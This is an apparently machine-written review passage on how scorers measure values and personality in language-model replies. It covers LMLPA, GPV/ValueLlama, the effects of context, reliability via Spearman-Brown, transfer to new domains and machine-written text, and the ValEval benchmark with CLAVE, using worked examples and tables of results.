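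*LMLPA* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2024) rewrites the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory as open questions about language. For example, the item about being depressed becomes a question about the extent to which the model generates text that expresses sadness, hopelessness or low energy. The model must answer in one sentence that includes a frequency word, from "always" to "never", and a reason.

When Zheng and colleagues listed the frequency words in the opposite order, GPT-4-Turbo's answer to a question about disrespectful text changed from "never" to "always". But the reasons it gave were consistent. It first said that it never generates such text, and then that it always tries to be respectful. A scorer that looked only for the frequency word would have recorded a complete reversal.

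Three people and three models then rated GPT-4-Turbo's 44 answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how well each model agreed with the human raters, measured by the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Scorer | One rater | Average of four raters |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large-MNLI (natural language inference) | 0.766 | 0.929 |
| Llama-3-8B (prompted) | 0.785 | 0.936 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (prompted) | 0.829 | 0.951 |

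The left-hand column is the relevant one for someone who plans to use the model alone. The better results in the right-hand column are for the average of one model and three people. A model that agrees well with people can still be an unstable scorer. When Zheng and colleagues reversed the order of the rating options, Llama-3's results changed so much (weighted kappa 0.28) that they stopped using it. GPT-4-Turbo's ratings changed much less (kappa 0.88).

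LMLPA avoids fixed answer options, but like any questionnaire, it still collects a model's descriptions of itself. *ValueBench* is closer to ordinary use because its prompts are requests for advice, which people also bring to chatbots.

### Statements extracted from a longer reply

Most replies don't answer a questionnaire item. Ye and colleagues built ValueLlama as part of a method called Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), which has four steps:

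1. Software splits the text into chunks of about 250 tokens.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo in their experiments, lists the "perceptions" in each chunk. These are short statements that each express one thing the author values.
3. ValueLlama scores every perception on every value, leaving some values unmeasured.
4. The average of the scores for each value is the final result, between −1 and +1.

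The instructions for the second step include a blog post by someone preparing for religious vows. The model should extract two perceptions from it, happiness at being back among former classmates and appreciation for a priest's teaching. Each perception has to make sense by itself, so "It was extremely nice" wouldn't qualify.

Mistakes in the extraction carry over into the scores, because ValueLlama's input does not include the original text. Ye and colleagues had four graduate students with training in psychology check 88 perceptions from 20 blog segments. On average, the students judged that 89.7% of the perceptions expressed a value and described the blogger accurately, 95.7% could not be split further, and 87.8% made sense on their own. They also estimated that the extraction had found 93.8% of the perceptions in the text.

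These are good results, but the sample was small and contained only blogs. Bloggers mostly write about their own lives, whereas chatbots often explain other people's views. If a reply sets out the arguments for and against a curfew, the extraction model has to decide which of them, if any, to attribute to the subject model. A check on blogs provides little evidence of how well it does this.

To measure subject models, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o write five questions for each value, many of them dilemmas, and put them to 17 models. On Schwartz's ten values, this produced 19,910 scored pairs of a perception and a value. In 86.8% of them, the single score pointed in the same direction (support or oppose) as the subject model's average for that value. The figure for human bloggers was almost the same, at 86.6%. But the agreement varies a great deal between values:

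| Value | Scored pairs | Same direction as the model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 7,188 | 96% |
| Self-direction | 3,202 | 83% |
| Conformity | 2,232 | 72% |
| Security | 1,923 | 87% |
| Universalism | 1,863 | 91% |
| Stimulation | 1,116 | 93% |
| Tradition | 981 | 58% |
| Benevolence | 653 | 97% |
| Hedonism | 551 | 60% |
| Power | 201 | 70% |

Achievement supplies more than a third of the pairs and raises the overall figure. The plain average of the ten percentages is 81%. About 81% of the single scores are "support", and about 84% of the pairs belong to a model whose average is also positive, so random pairing would produce 71% agreement. Corrected for chance as in kappa, the overall 86.8% becomes about 0.55. Each average also comes from the same single scores that Ye and colleagues compare with it, so agreement will rarely fall much below half, and the results for tradition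 and hedonism are not far above that.

This isn't necessarily caused by the scorer, since a subject model may well defend tradition in one answer and reject it in another. In that case, its average for tradition is a poor guide to its next answer. For power, the main problem is the small amount of data, with 201 pairs across 17 models, or about twelve per model.

GPV and *ValueBench* can give opposite results for the same model. Llama-2-7B scores 9.0 out of 10 for conformity on *ValueBench* but −0.65 on GPV's scale from −1 to +1. The two methods use different questions, and GPV's dilemmas often set conformity against another value, as in a choice between following the team's plan and following one's own. ValueLlama's prompt also doesn't define conformity, which may contribute to the difference. A conformity score therefore means little unless the researchers publish the questions and the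 scorer's prompt.

Gjurković developed a similar method for personality, called SIMPA. It compares a writer's statements with items from validated questionnaires and treats a close match in meaning as evidence for the trait the item measures. The items belong to narrow facets of broad traits, so a writer may provide enough evidence for depressiveness but none for impulsiveness, although both are facets of neuroticism. Unlike a whole-reply classifier in its default form, SIMPA can leave a trait unscored when it finds too little evidence, and it lets a researcher trace each score back to the statements behind it.

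### Scoring the whole reply

A list of extracted statements omits the connections between them. Suppose a reply gives four reasons to keep a steady job, then concludes that the user should resign anyway. GPV would probably give this reply a positive score for security, because four statements favour security and only one goes against it. A scorer that processes the whole reply can give the conclusion the most weight.

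A scorer can only read a reply's conclusion together with the reasons for it if the conclusion fits within the scorer's input limit. Splitting the reply into overlapping chunks, as Zhu and colleagues did with interviews, keeps all the text but separates the conclusion from the reasons, as scoring single statements does.

The scorer also has to fit every reply into the labels it has. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a prompted Llama-3.3-70B to sort replies about self-interest and human oversight into fixed categories. On replies that took a clear position, its labels matched those of two reviewers 96% of the time. One reviewer was the study's author, who labelled 20 replies, and the other was an AI assistant, which labelled all 60 in the sample. Llama mislabelled replies in which the model misread the question, for example by discussing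 the user's situation instead of its own, because it had no category for them.

Rating scales can hide similar problems. On the scale that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used for whole replies, 6 means that a reply strongly reflects a value and 1 means that it doesn't reflect it. A reply that attacks tradition therefore gets the same score as one that doesn't mention it. They reduced the problem by comparing replies with users' value profiles only on the values that a separate classifier had found in the scenario. This excludes values unrelated to the scenario, but the scores still don't distinguish replies that oppose a relevant value from replies that ignore it.

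Refusals are difficult for both approaches. "I can't help with that" supports security if the question was how to hire a hitman, but the sentence alone expresses no clear value. GPV may extract nothing from it, which leaves the refusal out of the average. A subject model that refuses most dangerous requests could then get its security score from the few it answered. *A Calibrated Instrument* handles harmful requests separately and scores only whether the model refused or complied. Llama agreed with the reviewers on 71 of 72 such replies.

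### When the prompt is part of the input

One solution for refusals is to show the scorer the prompt as well, as the FULCRA evaluator does, but the scorer may then attribute the user's expressed values to the subject model.

This could easily happen in the experiment in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025), which tested whether an instruction in the prompt can make a model express a chosen value. Wizard-Vicuna-13B, an old open model, wrote the next turn in each of 1,000 everyday dialogues. In one condition the prompt only asked for a short response, and in the other it also named one of Schwartz's ten values. Abbo and Belpaeme then used a DeBERTa classifier trained on ValueNet to detect the value in the new turn and the one before it, which Wizard-Vicuna had not written. They included the earlier turn to give the classifier some context.

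They also ran the classifier on the last two turns of each original dialogue, so their counts show how much the earlier text matters. With the plain instruction, and pooled over all ten values, the classifier found a value in 81% of cases where it had also found that value in the original dialogue, and in 37% of cases where it hadn't. The subject model may have taken up the values of the conversation, or the classifier may simply have scored the turn that appears in both inputs. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Researchers could test them by scoring each reply with and without its prompt, and by scoring the prompt with an empty reply. If the score with an empty reply predicts the final score, the classifier is mostly measuring the prompt.

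The score for a value combines four counts:

S = gains + retained − losses − 0.5 × absent

Gains are dialogues in which the value appears only after the new turn, and losses are those in which it disappears. "Retained" means that it is there both before and after, and "absent" that it is there neither time. For self-direction, the plain instruction led to 175 gains, 192 retained, 118 losses and 515 absent:

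S = 175 + 192 − 118 − 257.5 = −8.5

Possible scores for this value ranged from −655 to 1,000, so a score of −8.5 becomes (−8.5 + 655) / 1,655, or 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the instruction named self-direction, the score rose to 0.85. The average over all ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83.

The classifier can output "supports", "neutral" or "opposes", but Abbo and Belpaeme counted both "neutral" and "opposes" as absence. The score would therefore not fall if a model instructed to express tradition instead mocked it in a dialogue that had been neutral. Abbo and Belpaeme acknowledge this limitation and suggest treating opposition as a separate label.

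The classifier's errors also make the exact size of the effect doubtful. Its weighted F1 on ValueNet's test set was 0.66, and self-direction, the value with the largest improvement, had the lowest macro F1, at 0.44. Before the subject model had written anything, the classifier found an average of four of the ten values in two turns of small talk, including power in 453 of the 1,000 dialogues, which seems like a lot. Still, the improvement is large and goes in the same direction for every value, so naming a value very likely did change the replies.

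### Does more context help?

Yeste and Rosso also tested how much surrounding text a scorer needs, in the study where they gave prompted models short explanations of the values. The scorer always labelled one sentence, given alone, with up to two sentences on either side, or within the whole document.

Long documents don't fit into DeBERTa's input, and cutting off the end could remove the very sentence it has to label. Yeste and Rosso therefore marked that sentence and added whole sentences around it until they reached 824 tokens. The table gives macro F1, without the added explanations:

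| Scorer | Sentence alone | With neighbours | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.285 |
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.242 | 0.207 | 0.280 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 0.198 | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, prompted | 0.215 | 0.193 | 0.171 |
| Mistral Large 123B, prompted | 0.208 | 0.216 | 0.202 |

The whole document helped both encoders, which had learned to use it during training, but clearly hurt Qwen. A few neighbouring sentences made DeBERTa-large worse, so the benefit doesn't grow steadily with the amount of text.

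Even for DeBERTa-base, the gain is the net result of many changes for better and worse. Adding the document changed the set of labels for 52.8% of the sentences. Of these, 25% became fully correct, 18% stopped being correct, and the rest were wrong both times. The values that gained most, such as hedonism and tradition, often depend on a situation that a single sentence doesn't describe.

Added text can also introduce errors. In one example, a commissioner admits that irregular arrivals need better handling, and the annotators labelled the sentence only with conformity to rules. DeBERTa got this right until Yeste and Rosso added explanatory entries about the security of society. It then predicted that value as well, apparently because the sentence was on a related topic. A user's prompt could mislead a scorer in the same way, although these experiments used political texts rather than chatbot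 replies. The results are a reason to train an encoder on prompts and replies together if it will receive both in use, and to test a prompted judge with and without the user's prompt.

### The same reply scored both ways

Suppose that a user asks whether to leave a permanent job to start a business. The reply, invented for this example, contains three statements. A scorer like ValueLlama produces these results for security:

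| Statement | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Save six months of living costs before you resign. | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| Don't let the fear of losing a steady income hold you back. | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Choose a company name that is easy to spell. | 0.3 | Unmeasured |

The third statement's relevance is below the threshold of 0.5, so it is not counted. The item-level score for the reply is (0.8 − 0.5) / 2, or +0.15. Counting the third statement as 0 would lower the score to +0.10. Relevance only determines whether a statement counts, so the first statement gets no extra weight for its relevance of 0.9.

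A whole-reply classifier with the labels −1, 0 and +1 gives the reply only one label. A score of +1 leaves out the encouragement to take a risk, −1 leaves out the advice to save, and 0 makes the reply look the same as one that is only about company names. If the classifier outputs probabilities, researchers can keep those instead of the label, but a probability of 0.5 for "supports" could mean either that the reply is mixed or that the classifier is unsure.

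A reply with a single, faintly positive statement could also average +0.15, so researchers who use item-level scoring should report how many statements they scored, how many support the value and how many oppose it.

Long replies can distort the results too. Suppose one reply contains ten statements that support security, each scored +1, and four other replies contain one opposing statement each, scored −1. Pooling all the statements, as GPV does, weights every statement equally and gives (10 − 4) / 14, or +0.43. Averaging within each reply and then across replies weights every reply equally and gives (1 − 4) / 5, or −0.60. The second method is usually fairer when comparing a model that writes long replies with one that writes short ones.

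### Averaging over many replies

A single reply says little about a subject model, whichever way researchers score it. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between subject models. If T is the variance from those differences and E is the variance from everything that changes from one reply to the next, the reliability of a single reply is

ρ = T / (T + E)

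Averaging K replies leaves T unchanged. If the errors are independent, it divides E by K, so the reliability becomes

ρ_K = T / (T + E/K) = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

The last expression is the Spearman-Brown formula. With a reliability of 0.2 for one reply, ten replies give 2 / 2.8, or 0.71:

| Replies averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 36 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.93 |

The formula applies to raters as well as replies. Given the LMLPA agreement of 0.829 for one rater, it gives 0.951 for four, which matches the figure Zheng and colleagues report.

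The formula also assumes that the added items are parallel, meaning that they measure the same thing equally well, as *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) notes in its comparison of 889 datasets of test responses. Real data often violates this assumption. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to five judge models from different companies and treats the result as an upper bound, because the judges aren't interchangeable. The same caution applies to replies, because fifty answers to one question average out random variation between runs but not the effect of the choice of question. Fifty different questions are therefore more useful.

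Reliability also depends on which models researchers compare. LMLPA's items were highly consistent with one another (0.87 to 0.94 on Cronbach's alpha, another measure of reliability), but the answers came from GPT-4-Turbo playing 250 roles whose traits ranged from one extreme to the other. Two assistants with similar training will differ far less, so T is smaller and researchers need more replies to tell them apart.

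Scoring more replies does not remove a systematic error. Suppose a scorer treats "consult a professional" as support for security, and one subject model adds this phrase to nearly every reply. If this makes the model's security scores 0.2 too high on average, their mean will still be 0.2 too high after fifty replies, while the random error shrinks to about a seventh of its original size. Reliability may even go up, because the formula counts any lasting difference between models as part of T, including a habit that biases the scores.

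High reliability is weak evidence that a score is right. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports reliabilities between 0.93 and 0.99 for a questionnaire about how models describe themselves, but as the title indicates, those descriptions didn't match the models' behaviour.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, show how large such errors can be even with a lot of text. They compared a classifier's results with expert labels for 14,569 sentences from news articles and manifestos. The counts of each value depended on the classification threshold. Averaging the probabilities avoids a threshold, but it understated the differences between manifestos and news. Adjusting the counts for the classifier's known error rates exaggerated those differences by up to 3.9 times. Labels from Gemma-2-9B,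 the best language model they tested, missed the total for the whole collection by 54% to 86%.

The most useful remedy was to correct the estimate for each group of texts using some expert-labelled documents from that group. The corrected estimates revealed 86% of the significant differences between languages, compared with 49% for plain counts. Researchers can do the same with subject models. Suppose a scorer gives one model an average of +0.40 for security over 1,000 replies. People label a random 100 of these, and their labels average +0.25, while the scorer's average for the same replies is +0.42. The scorer is 0.17 too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the model is +0.23. A second subject model needs its own labelled sample, because the scorer may misjudge its style by a different amount.

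## Transfer to new wording, new topics and machine-written text

A scorer's error rates depend on the kind of text it labels. Test text is in-domain if it comes from the same source as the training text, and out-of-domain otherwise. For a scorer trained on Reddit comments or student essays, nearly every chatbot reply is out-of-domain. Even a scorer trained on chatbot replies has to label text with new topics and phrasing whenever a developer releases another model.

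### Personality models on text from other sources

In *Automatic Extraction of Personality from Text*, Akrami, Fernquist and colleagues (2019) trained Big Five models on one kind of text and tried them on two others. They collected short Swedish texts from forums and news-site comment sections, and had 18 psychology students rate them from −3 to 3. One training set had 39,370 texts, almost all with a single rating. The other had about 2,770 texts, with an average of 4.5 ratings each, and almost all of them were texts that a student had already placed at one end of a scale.

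The small set worked much better. A language model fine-tuned on it had an average R-squared of 0.49 on held-back forum texts, compared with −0.02 for one fine-tuned on the large set. Akrami and colleagues then ran the better model on 186 cover letters and 68 self-descriptions, whose writers had completed Big Five questionnaires. The table gives R-squared:

| Trait | Forum texts | Cover letters | Self-descriptions |
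|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.55 | −0.36 | −2.75 |
| Extraversion | 0.34 | −0.41 | −0.89 |
| Openness | 0.40 | −0.69 | −1.67 |
| Agreeableness | 0.75 | −4.56 | −5.72 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.39 | −0.70 | −1.16 |
| Average | 0.49 | −1.34 | −2.44 |

Every figure for the new texts is below zero, so predicting the group's average for everyone would have been more accurate. Agreeableness, the easiest trait to predict on the forums, had the worst results elsewhere.

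This doesn't prove that nothing carried over, because R-squared combines three different faults:

R² = r² − (r − k)² − d²

Here r is the correlation between predicted and true scores, k is the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the true scores, and d is the gap between their averages, in standard deviations of the true scores. Suppose a model's predictions rank people with some skill (r = 0.3) and have the right spread (k = 1), but are one standard deviation too high (d = 1). R-squared is then 0.09 − 0.49 − 1, or −1.40. A researcher who only wants to rank subject models could accept a constant error like this one. Akrami and colleagues don't report correlations, so it is unclear how accurate the ranking remained.

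The model's average squared error was smaller on the cover letters (0.97) than on the forum texts (1.28). R-squared still fell below zero because the letter writers' questionnaire scores varied much less than the forum ratings, so predicting the average score for every writer would have given an even smaller error. For agreeableness, the reported errors imply a variance of about 0.26 among the letter writers, compared with 2.33 in the forum set, for which Akrami and colleagues had deliberately picked extreme texts.

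Novikov and colleagues point out in their review that the labels changed along with the text. The model had learned to predict readers' impressions, but the new labels came from the writers themselves. Some of the failure may therefore be due to the change in labels rather than the switch to cover letters.

The results of the other tests in the review look better. An and Levitan trained models on Facebook posts and on transcribed speech, and tested each on the other source. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.60 on one source and from 0.61 to 0.53 on the other. If An and Levitan split the scores at the median, these drops correspond to correlations falling from about 0.51 to 0.31 and from about 0.34 to 0.09. Jaidka and colleagues found that models of stress and empathy transferred better from Twitter to Facebook than the other way round. Novikov and colleagues conclude that text-based models do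 substantially worse outside their training domain but stay above chance, though they found only a handful of such tests among 220 articles.

### From human text to machine text

All of those tests used text by people. Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, studied the step to machine text, for emotions in English and for the Big Five in Arabic. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote short texts to order. Each text had to express one emotion or trait without naming it. Alsadhan then fine-tuned encoders on human text, on this AI text or on both, and tested them on each kind separately. The table gives average F1 scores:

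| Training text | Test text | Emotion (English) | Personality (Arabic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Human | AI | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| AI | Human | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| AI | AI | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Both | Human | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Both | AI | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The emotion classifiers barely transferred in either direction. With ten emotions, guessing would give an F1 of about 0.10. The result is hard to interpret because the labels Alsadhan lists for the human datasets don't include disgust, trust or anticipation, and it is unclear how a classifier trained on human text could have learned those three.

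The personality classifier trained on human text did better on AI text than on human text, which is only weak evidence of transfer. The human dataset has just 1,335 texts, and the classifier hadn't learned much from it. If an AI text counts as positive only for the trait in its prompt, a classifier that labels every text positive for every trait gets an F1 of 0.33, so this classifier's 0.54 on AI text shows some skill but not a lot.

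Results also varied with the model that wrote the text, from 0.29 for Llama 3 to 0.53 for Mistral. Alsadhan warns that the dataset is too small for firm comparisons between models. If the gap is real, the same scorer would rate one model's text much more accurately than another's.

Training on both human-written and machine-written text improved personality classification, raising F1 on human texts from 0.45 to 0.66, but slightly worsened emotion classification. Alsadhan attributes the gain to the shortage of Arabic training data, not to anything specific to personality.

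The labels on the AI texts are the traits in the prompts, not readers' judgements, so an F1 of 0.83 shows that language models write in recognisably different ways when told to portray different traits. It does not show whether people would see those traits in the texts. A model that has to portray an extravert in about 45 words may also exaggerate the trait, which it has no reason to do when answering a user's question about tax.

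A classifier for fiction had a better test and performed almost as well on machine-written stories as on human ones. In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) used encoders trained on human fiction to label how each sentence of a story presents physical space, for example as somewhere a character acts, as atmosphere or as neutral description. Before the encoders were run on stories by four language models, two annotators labelled 600 sentences from those stories by hand. The encoders chose the right label for 78.0% of them. Their macro F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.82 (English) and 0.85 (German) on human fiction.

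Rohrbacher and colleagues compare the 78.0% with the 79.2% of sentences on which the two annotators agreed before discussing their differences. This comparison makes the encoders look somewhat closer to human performance than they are. If the annotators settled each disagreement by choosing one of their two labels, their original labels matched the final ones about 90% of the time on average.

The encoders were less accurate on text from Mistral 3.2 (72.0% in English and 62.7% in German) than on text from the other three models (77% to 85%). Mistral sometimes wrote garbled sentences, which the annotators marked as containing no space. The encoders had been trained only on well-formed prose and tended to label these sentences as containing a space. Across all four models, they made this error on 41% of the sentences without a space, and over half of the errors were on Mistral's text. A count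 based on the encoders' labels would therefore overstate how much space Mistral describes.

Narrative space is probably easier to define than benevolence, so this result doesn't show that value scorers transfer equally well. The same check would be a suitable way to test them.

### The ValEval benchmark

Yao, Yi and Xie, in *CLAVE* (2024), built a much larger test for values. Their benchmark, ValEval, has more than 13,000 items, each with a text, a value and a label. It covers three value systems, and each has an out-of-domain test set from a different source:

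| Value system | Training and original test set | Out-of-domain test set |
|---|---|---|
| 14 social risks, such as hate speech and financial crime | Replies by Alpaca-7B to questions from BeaverTails | Replies to questions from Do-Not-Answer, another safety dataset |
| Schwartz's ten values | Replies from FULCRA | Replies to questions from Do-Not-Answer |
| Five moral foundations | Paragraphs by language models from DeNEVIL | Moral Stories, short accounts of people who follow or break a norm |

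Social risks have two labels, one for replies that carry the risk and one for replies that don't. Schwartz's values and moral foundations have three, for text that adheres to the value, opposes it or is unrelated to it. Three annotators with a background in psychology or a related field labelled every item, and the majority label was used. The annotators agreed 87.7% of the time on social risks, 85.0% on Schwartz's values and 72.6% on moral foundations.

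The training sets are small, with at most 100 examples per label for each value. Each original test set has 1,000 items, and each out-of-domain set has about 400.

A third kind of test set, with 600 to 800 items per value system, contains reworded versions of the original test items. Mistral-Large wrote them and people removed the bad ones. Some edits paraphrase the item or swap in synonyms but keep the label. Others reverse the label with as few changes as possible. A scorer can fail by reacting to irrelevant words or by missing the few that matter, and the results don't separate these two errors.

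A small change in wording can change a fine-tuned classifier's label. In one example, a user complains about people who don't do what they are supposed to. A fine-tuned Llama-2-7B correctly labelled a reply that began "Take a break and regroup", but mislabelled a paraphrase that gave the same advice and began "Take a moment to relax and reassess". Researchers can test their own scorer for this without labelled data by paraphrasing a subject model's replies and counting how many labels change.

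### Social risks and scores below half

These are the accuracies on social risks, in per cent:

| Scorer | Original | Reworded | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 84.9 | 81.2 | 89.6 |
| GPT-2-Large, fine-tuned | 85.9 | 65.3 | 24.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 83.6 | 68.6 | 22.4 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 88.6 | 76.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | 88.3 | 78.5 | 74.1 |
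| Crowdworkers | 86.0 | 86.0 | 89.2 |

On the original test set, the fine-tuned models are about as good as GPT-4, or slightly better. Their scores drop by 10 to 21 points when the wording changes, and most drop far more on new questions. Using a larger model makes the drop smaller but doesn't eliminate it. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers, who had no training examples to overfit to, do best on the new questions.

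Flipping a coin between two labels gives 50%, so a score of 22.4% requires a scorer that is consistently wrong. Llama-2-7B and Kaleido, which Yao and colleagues also tested, both scored 22.43%. Two such different models are unlikely to get the same score unless both gave the same answer almost every time, and that answer was right for 22.43% of the replies.

The scorers probably answered "carries the risk" on Do-Not-Answer, which consists of questions that a careful model should refuse. The published examples from it are refusals. In one, a user asks how to poison someone, the reply declines and suggests seeking help, and Llama mislabels the reply. The scorers had apparently learned to react to the dangerous subject, or to wording typical of Alpaca's replies, and couldn't recognise unfamiliar refusals as safe.

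If this reading is right, a scorer that always answered "no risk" would have got about 78%, more than any of the fine-tuned models. The error rate of Mistral-7B can also be estimated. Accuracy is an average of the accuracy on risky replies and the accuracy on safe ones, weighted by how common they are. If Mistral caught every risky reply, then

0.535 = 0.224 × 1 + 0.776 × x

which gives an x of 0.40. Mistral would have labelled 60% of the safe replies as risky. A developer who used it to compare two models could conclude that the one with more refusals was the more dangerous.

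### Schwartz's values and the crowdworkers

On Schwartz's values, the fine-tuned models show no such collapse:

| Scorer | Original | Reworded | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 53.8 | 68.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-2-Large, fine-tuned | 69.0 | 60.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 64.3 | 58.8 | 77.7 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 76.3 | 70.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | 78.0 | 70.6 | 83.3 |
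| Crowdworkers | 60.2 | 68.7 | 88.9 |

Mistral-7B is almost exactly as accurate on the new, out-of-domain questions as on the original ones, and the two smaller models improve. But GPT-4 and the crowdworkers also improve, by 18 and 29 points, which suggests that the new questions are easier. Mistral-7B goes from 16 points ahead of the crowdworkers to 13 points behind them.

The out-of-domain set may be easy because most of its items have the same label. Yao and colleagues tried several more elaborate ways of prompting, such as having three copies of a model debate the answer. Three of these methods scored only 16%, 25% and 41% on the original set, but all scored exactly 82.35% out of domain. They probably gave the same answer nearly every time, as with the social risks. If so, a constant answer beats Mistral on this set, and Mistral's steady accuracy is weak evidence of its robustness.

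On the original set, all four fine-tuned models beat the crowdworkers, whose answers Yao and colleagues had combined in groups of three. The correct labels came from annotators with relevant degrees, who had studied the theory in textbooks and papers. The models had up to 100 examples of those annotators' decisions for each label and value. The crowdworkers had the guidelines but no such training, so the result doesn't mean that a model such as GPT-2-Large understands values better than people do. GPT-4, which had only a definition, did even worse than the crowdworkers.

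The annotators must have followed conventions that the definitions don't spell out, for example about how weak a connection must be to count as "unrelated". Fine-tuned classifiers learn such conventions quickly. This helps researchers who want labels in the style of these annotators, but a classifier that outperforms the crowdworkers may not do well on other data, as the out-of-domain column shows.

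### Moral foundations

All the fine-tuned models did poorly on moral foundations outside the original set. Mistral-7B scored 67.6% on the original set, 47.0% on reworded texts and 29.0% on Moral Stories, where guessing among three labels would give 33%. GPT-4 with a plain prompt scored 39.0%, 54.2% and 25.3% on the same three sets. The type of text seems to matter a great deal. Moral Stories describes what people do, and Kaleido, which was trained on descriptions of actions, was the only scorer to get more than half of it right (64.8%).

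The human scores for this part are doubtful. An earlier preprint by Yao and colleagues used test sets of different sizes and reported very different results for the models, such as 93.7% for Mistral on reworded texts. Yet the crowdworkers' scores on the reworded texts (82.7%) and on Moral Stories (49.3%) are identical in both versions. These scores may come from the older test sets, in which case they can't be compared with the models' scores on the new ones.

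### CLAVE

Fine-tuned models learn the annotators' conventions but perform poorly on new text, while large prompted models handle new text better but follow those conventions less closely. Yao and colleagues propose CLAVE, a method that combines both kinds of model. A large model reduces each reply to a few general statements, called value concepts, and a small fine-tuned model judges those.

For example, one reply explains how to break into a house at night and another how to keep a hostage from escaping. The two texts share few words, but both fit the concept "providing steps to commit illegal activities". A scorer that has learned to judge this concept can score the second reply without having seen a question about hostages.

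To prepare the method for a value, Yao and colleagues build a stored set of concepts from the labelled training examples:

1. Software groups similar examples, using text embeddings.
2. GPT-4 reads four examples at a time, with their labels, and lists the features that explain the labels. Each feature has to be essential to the decision, general enough for similar cases, and limited to one point.
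3. Software clusters concepts that mean nearly the same thing and keeps the most typical one from each cluster.
4. A small model, such as Mistral-7B, learns to predict the label from the concepts.

Scoring a new reply takes three steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts the concepts that bear on the value.
2. Software compares each one with the stored set. If the closest match has a similarity above 0.7, the stored concept replaces the new one. Otherwise the new one stays.
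3. The small model receives the definition of the value and the concepts, and the label with the highest probability is the result.

It is unclear whether the small model also receives the reply. Yao and colleagues include the reply when they describe the method, but their published prompt contains only the definition and the concepts. Without the reply, the small model can't correct a concept that GPT-4 got wrong.

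The threshold of 0.7 is a compromise. If it is too low, the software swaps in stored concepts that don't really fit, and if it is too high, the small model has to judge many concepts it wasn't trained on, where it is clearly less accurate.

The table compares two small models with and without CLAVE. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test set | Mistral-7B alone | Mistral-7B in CLAVE | Llama-2-7B alone | Llama-2-7B in CLAVE |
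|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social risks, original | 88.6 | 88.4 | 83.6 | 85.0 |
| Social risks, reworded | 76.5 | 84.0 | 68.6 | 78.8 |
| Social risks, out-of-domain | 53.5 | 88.7 | 22.4 | 85.4 |
| Schwartz, original | 76.3 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 69.9 |
| Schwartz, reworded | 70.9 | 75.1 | 58.8 | 82.1 |
| Schwartz, out-of-domain | 76.2 | 82.5 | 77.7 | 83.7 |
| Moral foundations, original | 67.6 | 67.6 | 59.3 | 63.6 |
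| Moral foundations, reworded | 47.0 | 51.3 | 45.7 | 49.0 |
| Moral foundations, out-of-domain | 29.0 | 35.3 | 28.0 | 34.5 |

CLAVE barely changes Mistral's scores on the original sets but raises them on all the others. The biggest gain, 35 points, is on new questions about social risks. However, GPT-4 with a plain prompt scored 89.6% on those questions, so researchers could leave out the small model for this task.

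The case for combining the two is stronger on Schwartz's values. CLAVE with Mistral beats plain GPT-4 by more than 20 points on the original set, because the small model has learned the annotators' conventions. Its 82.5% out of domain is less impressive, because always giving the same answer seems to score about as well. On Moral Stories, CLAVE still scores close to chance.

CLAVE also makes better use of small training sets. When Yao and colleagues increased the number of examples per value, Llama-2-7B alone sometimes got worse on out-of-domain text, presumably because it was learning the peculiarities of its training text, but CLAVE did not. A small training set with diverse concepts also gave better results than a random one.

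Yao and colleagues put the cost of training CLAVE and scoring with it at $50 for one value system, presumably mostly for GPT-4. Fine-tuning cost $90 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and $106 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, while Mistral-7B alone required only their own GPU. The social risks data has nearly 5,000 items, so CLAVE cost about one cent per reply and value. At that rate, scoring 10,000 replies on ten values would have cost about $1,000.

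CLAVE also depends on a commercial model, so other teams can reproduce its scores only while OpenAI offers that version of GPT-4.

Yao and colleagues have since used CLAVE in their Value Compass platform to score 33 language models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. These models are much newer than Alpaca-7B, whose replies make up the original social-risk data, so the accuracies on ValEval may not apply to them.

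### How a change in error rates looks like a change in values

Suppose that 30% of a subject model's replies express achievement. A scorer has a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 0.8. Its specificity is 0.9, which means that it correctly leaves unflagged 90% of the replies that don't express the value. The share of replies it flags is

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

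With these invented numbers, that is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

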